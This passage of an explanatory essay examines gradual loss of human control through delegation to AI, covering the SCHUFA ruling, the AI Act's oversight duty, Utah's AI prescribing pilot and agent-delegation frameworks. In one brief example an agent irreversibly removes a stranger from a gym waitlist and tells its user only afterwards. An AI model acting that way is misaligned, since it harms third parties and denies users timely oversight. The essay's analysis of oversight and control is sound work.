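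The council could have paid to keep the option of taking the decisions back. Suppose that spending 1 a year to keep a few caseworkers in practice would have held the cost of going back at 4. After three years the council would have spent 3, and it could still gain 16 by taking the decisions back. The spending is worthwhile if the chance that the council will want to take them back is more than 3 in 16, or about 19%.

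The conclusion depends heavily on the cost growing faster than the benefit. If the software's mistakes hurt twice as many people each year, the benefit of going back might also double, from 20 to 40 to 80, and remain five times the cost. The cost can't double forever, because a council has only so many caseworkers to lose. Going back may also still be possible after it stops being worth the cost. If a scandal raised the benefit to 50, the council would have good reason to spend 32.

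### What speed adds

Cheaper AI can quickly change which delegations make sense. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a task costs $50 when a person does it and $100 when a machine does, the machine's price would fall below $8 within a year at that rate. An employer who has good reason to keep the person this year might therefore have good reason to switch to the machine next year.

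The tasks are also getting longer. Krook cites an estimate from March 2025 that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A user who hands over a day's work at once has fewer natural occasions to check it than one who hands over ten minutes' work at a time.

Rapid change leaves less time to find out whether an automated system is reliable enough to trust. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester has to see about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. A council that decides ten claims a day would need 300 days. If its supplier replaces the model every four months, the council will never finish testing one version before the next arrives. It could test each version on old claims in an afternoon, but the results would be useful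 only if the council knows the right decisions for those claims and new claims resemble them.

People also have less time to maintain their skills, and may stop acquiring them before a machine can do the work, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to read medical scans, fewer will train as radiologists. Training one takes many years, so a hospital that later finds it still needs radiologists can't get them quickly.

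Governments and the public have less time to adapt. If the cost of going back doubled every six months instead of every year, the council would have 14 months to act, which may be less than a public inquiry takes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people needed decades to learn about the dangers of spam, online radicalisation and social media. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that print changed public opinion over generations, whereas chatbots may do so within months or years, mostly in private conversations.

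A fast change may have one advantage for people who want to stay in control, because they are more likely to notice it. A town that loses a thousand office jobs in a year will probably protest more than one that loses them over thirty years.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control treat people as onlookers. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down, such as resistance from the people affected. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recently, American screenwriters have gone on strike to demand rules on AI, and activists have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data.

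Jedlička expects such conflicts to grow. People whose income depends on AI would defend it, while those who had lost their jobs or independence to it would organise against it. People also tend to resist when they feel a freedom they value is threatened. The results would differ from place to place because the European Union and China, for example, govern AI through very different institutions. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

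He also proposes the idea of a "social singularity", a point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how AI develops. This could happen before that AI exists. If many people expect disempowerment, their reactions might therefore prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, including regulation, taxes and cultural norms against overly independent AI, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Jedlička is right that they say little about how political conflict would unfold, and his objection is a reason to think a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment is less likely.

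The argument that people would resist does less to show that they would keep control, because they can resist and lose. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and many protests succeed because the police are unwilling to crush them. If AI replaced both the workers and the police, people would have less power to resist just when they had more reason to. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early.

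Early decisions can also last a long time. Jedlička cites an 1846 law that settled a dispute between British railways over track width. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a society could get stuck with its dependence on AI, but it could also get stuck with its safeguards. Once firms have hired reviewers and courts have ruled on their duties, human review becomes hard to remove too.

### Slow organisations

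Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how quickly delegation will spread. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a hospital might take many years to delegate what a model could already do, which would leave time for testing, training and new rules.

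This seems right for hospitals and ministries, where a new tool has to fit in with laws, contracts and old computer systems, but less so for individual users. Many software developers stopped manually approving their agents' actions within months, without waiting for their employers to reorganise. A new firm built around AI may also replace an older one that adopts it slowly, although ministries face no such competition.

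Delegations can also accumulate when change is slow. The shop manager took two years to hand over her ordering, and nobody rushed her. Kapoor and colleagues give a good reason to expect more time for correction, but that time helps only if people use it.

### When dependence becomes disempowerment

A society can depend on something without losing control of it. Modern cities can't function without electricity, but voters and governments can still change who runs the grid, what electricity costs and how it is generated. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore consider people permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over the direction of their civilisation and permanently lose every realistic way of getting it back. Meaningful influence requires institutions through which people can set important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but it doesn't require people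 to supervise every action.

By this standard, the town council is dependent after three years but not disempowered. It could still take the decisions back if voters were willing to pay for it. It would be much closer to disempowerment if no caseworkers were left to hire, the law required the software, and voters learned about its performance only from the supplier's chatbot.

Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. This is a serious difficulty for Kulveit and colleagues. They explain plausibly how people could lose influence, but their claim that the loss would be permanent relies on machines replacing people almost everywhere, which nobody has observed. Data on individuals, such as the findings of *Who's in Charge?*, can't supply the missing evidence because they don't show whether citizens can still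 change a law.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing their hypothesis more directly by measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become. These figures could show whether people's influence was falling, but not that it would never recover. Waiting for proof that the loss was permanent would be unwise, since by then nobody could act on it. Even a temporary loss of control can be bad enough, as it was for Britney Spears during her 13-year conservatorship.

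### What AI experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in AI risk to compare 24 dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which included people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Possible results included people feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life and becoming mentally weaker. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, and 127 reported expertise in this one.

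The five risks that experts rated most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Loss of agency was not among them, but Kulveit and colleagues think competition and concentrated power would contribute to people losing control. If organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 18.0% for the centralisation of power.

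The experts also considered a future in which governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Even then, they gave each of the 24 dangers more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Only five stayed above 10%, and loss of agency was not one of them, so its chance was between 5% and 10%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

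These numbers are the experts' opinions, not a tested forecast. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The definition also covers both harm to individuals and loss of collective control, so an expert could have had either in mind.

Other features of the survey may have made the danger look smaller. Five years is a short time for a gradual process, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic slow change in society. A closely related risk, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, ranked very differently depending on the question asked. It came 20th out of 24 for severity, but 8th when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

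## Laws and designs that limit what is handed over

A town council can refuse to let software decide housing claims, but a claimant can't make that choice. Laws can protect people in the claimant's position by forbidding some delegations and attaching conditions to others. Designers can build limits into a machine, for example by making an agent ask before it does something it can't undo. Neither kind of limit is easy to enforce, because a person may remain officially in charge of a decision long after a machine has begun to determine it.

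### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions that have legal effects or affect a person to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

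The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole in the rule. A bank could buy its assessments from another company and have an employee sign the letters, so that neither firm appears to make an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case of this kind in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to let her see its data and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

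It was undisputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, but the CJEU had to decide whether calculating a score counts as making a decision under Article 22. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that a score with such a decisive role is itself a decision.

The CJEU's main reason was that a narrower reading would leave people like OQ unprotected. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the court had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information, and the bank generally could not have provided it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which organisations must obey even if nobody complains. SCHUFA therefore needed to qualify for one of the three exceptions, and the CJEU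 left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, questioned whether a score can be a decision. SCHUFA does the same calculation whether a bank follows the score blindly or hardly looks at it. After the judgment, a score may count as a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank but not to another, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it. But it would be worse if scores never counted as decisions, because firms could then avoid the rule by dividing a decision between them.

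If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may simply be following the score, or they may have found that those 97 couldn't afford the loan. One way to find out is to compare applicants with similar incomes and debts whose scores fall just above and just below the bank's threshold. If the bank lends to most of those above the threshold and almost none of those below it, the score is determining its decisions.

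Staff can also start deferring to a score without anyone changing the software. A loan officer might overrule it in one case in five in her first year and one in a hundred in her third. On the CJEU's reasoning, her growing deference could turn the score from advice into an automated decision, and the bank would notice only if it recorded how often she overruled it. The same could happen with software that ranks job applicants. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection regulator pointed out that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions for others, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

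### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, organisations can automate most significant decisions if they have a lawful basis for using the data. They must also tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

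The British Act is clearer than Article 22 about token reviewers. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation isn't exempt just because an employee signs the letters without reading them. But the Act also moves much of the work from the organisation to the person affected. An EU lender needs an exception before it automates, whereas a British lender can usually automate first and deal with complaints later. If its software wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 50 of them contest the decision, the right to contest doesn't help the other 950. Still, many applicants benefit from an answer within a minute, and a hurried employee might not have treated them any better.

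In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, its policy officer Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warned that a company might be able to call automation "necessary" only because it had designed its service that way. Under such a test, an organisation could use its earlier delegation to justify continued delegation. For example, a council that had let its caseworkers leave could argue that it now needed the software.

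The proposal has not become law, so Article 22 still applies in its original form. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states left out the change to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on the wider data package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), but negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Members of the Parliament had proposed 1,840 amendments by August, and the lead negotiators want committees to vote before February 2027, according to the Croatian magazine Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*.

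### A duty to make systems overseeable

The EU's AI Act starts with the people who build the machine. It imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the duty of human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which means enabling the overseers to:

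- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

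An overseer might approve everything even if the provider supplies a stop button, a clear display and a warning about automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that "effective" oversight is still hard to define and that testing for compliance will be complex. The most direct test would be to plant mistakes among real cases and count how many the overseers catch, as Anthropic did when it tested approvals in Claude Code.

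Providers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Machinery, including cobots, will come under separate rules that must provide a similar level of protection by August 2028.

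A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then make only small changes. Regulators will have to decide when a series of small updates amounts to a significant change. Users face a similar decision when they grant a system many small permissions that may add up to a large one.

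The July regulation also weakened a general duty to make sure staff know enough about AI. Employers now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning. The AI Act still requires organisations to assign trained and competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but that duty has been delayed too.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. Because the policies assume that people can, they also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can reassure critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

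Whether oversight helps depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a council's software wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 valid housing claims, and overseers catch two of those mistakes. If the council would otherwise have used the software unsupervised, oversight reduces wrongful rejections from 10 to 8. But suppose caseworkers deciding alone would have wrongly rejected only 6, and the council bought the software because a legal requirement for oversight made it seem safe. The requirement has then helped to raise wrongful rejections from 6 to 8.

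Green proposes that institutions take on more of the oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then have to review and approve this case before the agency could use the algorithm.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires more than a human at the end of the process. If people can't effectively oversee a high-risk system, its provider shouldn't be allowed to sell it. This is a good reply if regulators test how well overseers perform, but if they check only for buttons and warnings, Article 14 will give systems the false legitimacy that Green describes.

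Besides catching errors, a caseworker can listen to a claimant explain unusual circumstances and be asked to account for the result. This is useful only if she has the information and authority to change the decision. Otherwise, talking to her cannot change the result, and the council can still blame her for it.

Green's alternative is also vulnerable to carelessness, since a committee can approve a contract as thoughtlessly as a caseworker approves a claim. But the committee can spend weeks on a single system, while the caseworker may have minutes for each of thousands of claims. The two approaches also work well together, because a committee could require evidence from planted mistakes before approving the system and every year afterward.

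### Utah's three stages

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which human review decreases according to a plan. An AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

| Patients | What a physician does | Can the physician prevent a mistake? |
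|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes, before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Only by reaching the patient in time |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Only if the sample includes the mistake and the physician reaches the patient in time |

The shop manager reduced her checks in a similar order without planning to, whereas Utah set out the stages in advance. The short list also limits what the AI decides at every stage.

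The number of patients measures the AI's experience but not its performance. If the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the physician can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physician notices every mistake and that future patients resemble past ones. A 3% risk of prescribing an ineffective cream may be acceptable, but the same risk of serious injury is not.

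Physicians should have three kinds of evidence before they stop approving prescriptions in advance. First, they should have recorded their own choices before seeing the AI's and found that the two agree, since approval alone may only reflect deference. Second, they should know how patients fared, which takes time because acne treatments often need weeks to work. Third, they should have tested the AI on rare but dangerous cases, such as pregnant patients, for whom some acne creams are unsuitable. If one patient in 100 is pregnant, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 will be, so testers would need to invent such cases.

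Moving to weekly samples requires evidence that reviewers have rarely had to correct the AI and that, when they did, they reached the patient before any harm occurred. It also requires a rule for going back. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, and a software update raises the AI's error rate from 1 in 200 prescriptions to 1 in 20. The table compares two possible rules.

| Return to full review after | Chance of a false alarm at 1 in 200 | Chance of detecting the problem at 1 in 20 |
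|---|---|---|
| 1 mistake in a week's 20 checks | 10% | 64% |
| 2 mistakes in four weeks' 80 checks | 6% | 91% |

The second rule is more reliable but slower. If the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, about 80 patients could receive a wrong one during those four weeks. It would be safer to use both rules, so that one mistake leads to a larger sample the following week and a second restores full review.

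Some events should reverse a step without statistical evidence. If the AI seriously harms a patient in a way that a physician would probably have prevented, the pilot should pause. If the company replaces the model or adds a medicine to the list, the new version should go back to the first stage, because the earlier version's record may not apply to it. Returning to an earlier stage must also remain practical. At three minutes each, approving 400 prescriptions a week takes 20 hours of physician time, so a company that has dismissed its physicians can't return to the first stage quickly.

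The pilot is a sensible place to try gradual delegation, since acne is common and rarely dangerous, and many people struggle to see a doctor. But good results with skin creams would be weak evidence about riskier drugs, so each new permission needs its own evidence. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

### Limits written into the delegation

Engineers can also make an agent's permissions depend on its record. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "graduated authority", in which an untested agent has a spending limit and mandatory oversight, and a proven one has more freedom. They point out that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. Their wider framework, which they propose but do not test, relies on explicit authority, verification and reversibility.

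**Authority.** The delegator specifies the agent's role, its resources, the operations it may perform and how often it must report. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) shows how much an ordinary instruction leaves out. If a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website, the instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may use any website or delegate work to others. In Tomašev and colleagues' framework, an agent that delegates part of its task passes on only the permissions needed for that part. An agent that manages someone's calendar might let a second agent read one day's entries but not change them. Permissions for sensitive systems would expire when the task ended, and the system would cancel them at once if the agent behaved suspiciously.

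**Verification.** People would delegate a task only if somebody could check the result precisely, and would otherwise divide it until somebody could check each part. Tomašev and colleagues call this "contract-first decomposition". For example, a traveller couldn't ask an agent to plan "a good holiday", because nobody could verify the result, but could ask it to find a refundable hotel for under £120 a night within a mile of the beach, which anyone can check. The traveller therefore has to decide what would make the holiday good, which helps to keep people in charge of choosing the goals. The weakness is that every part can pass its check while the whole fails, as when the hotel and flights meet every condition but the holiday falls in the monsoon season.

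Besides direct checks and independent audits, Tomašev and colleagues suggest two more technical options, a cryptographic proof and a vote among several agents. A cryptographic proof can show that the right program ran correctly, but not that its decision was wise. A vote is of little use if the agents are built on the same model and make the same mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues warn about such a "cognitive monoculture".

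**Reversibility.** If an agent fails at a task that is easy to undo, the system can give the task to another agent. If the task is critical and irreversible, the agent must stop or call a human. An agent should also always ask before taking an irreversible action. This rule could have protected the stranger whom Andrew Bird's agent removed from the gym's waiting list, but the agent would have had to recognise first that it couldn't restore the place, and it told Bird so only afterwards.

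When agents delegate to other agents, the user can't check every agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so in practice a company or insurer would have to accept the liability. If the agents stop too often, the user will go back to approving requests without reading them.

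All this checking takes time and money. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury, and that agents competing on price would skip expensive checks. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks in areas such as finance and health. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as monitoring and penalties, will work well on AI agents that act very fast, on a huge scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. He calls for new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and settle who is liable for them.

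### People who never agreed to the delegation

A contract between a user and an agent does little for other people the agent affects. The member who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had not agreed to deal with Bird's agent, just as OQ had not asked SCHUFA to assess her. To challenge what happened, people in their position have to know about it and find somebody who can put it right.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for the necessary safeguards in 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. The table shows how many documents clearly described each feature.

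| Feature | Documents |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records for monitoring what it does | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
| Checks that are independent of the agent | 4 |
| Ways to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| Ways to challenge an action | 1 |

The low numbers don't prove that the safeguards are missing, since companies may have some they don't publish. Shi and DiFranzo also chose documents that describe agents in detail, not a representative sample. Researchers who want to show that an agent can complete a task have little reason to describe a complaints procedure. But even if a procedure exists, people harmed by an agent need to be able to find it before they can use it.

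Shi and DiFranzo argue that good records can even distract from this problem. A company may have a complete log of its agent's actions while the person affected doesn't know anything happened. They suggest that a third party may need only a few facts: what the agent did to them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get the action corrected. The gym's software could have provided most of this by sending the removed member an automatic message with a link to restore the booking.

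Existing law covers such cases poorly. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people who never agreed to a delegation, but only from decisions with serious effects, and losing a place in a Pilates class is unlikely to qualify. The GDPR also doesn't apply to what individuals do for purely personal purposes, which could include asking an agent to book a class. The business whose system the agent uses is often the only party that can identify and contact the people affected, so it makes sense to require that business to notify them.

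### What large companies disclose

Companies could limit their own delegation without a law, but few say much about it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including the top 100. Only four of the top 100 acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk of AI, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. All four were in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and web search. Among the largest 1,000 companies, an estimated 0.4% acknowledged loss of human agency (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 3.1%).

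Many more companies, 71 of the top 100, reported at least one measure on AI risks in general, but they rarely gave enough detail to show which risk it addressed. Readers therefore cannot tell from these documents how much the companies are doing to preserve human agency. Some may require human review without describing it as a way to preserve agency. The sample also left out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed.

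Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks and say which measures address each one. They cite evidence that compulsory reporting can change behaviour. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe.

Delegation is harder to measure than emissions, but a company could publish the share of important decisions that nobody reviews, how often reviewers overrule the machine, and how long staff would need to take over the work again. These figures would reveal changes too gradual to notice from month to month. They would need auditing, because a reviewer told to overrule 2% of decisions could do so without reading any of them.
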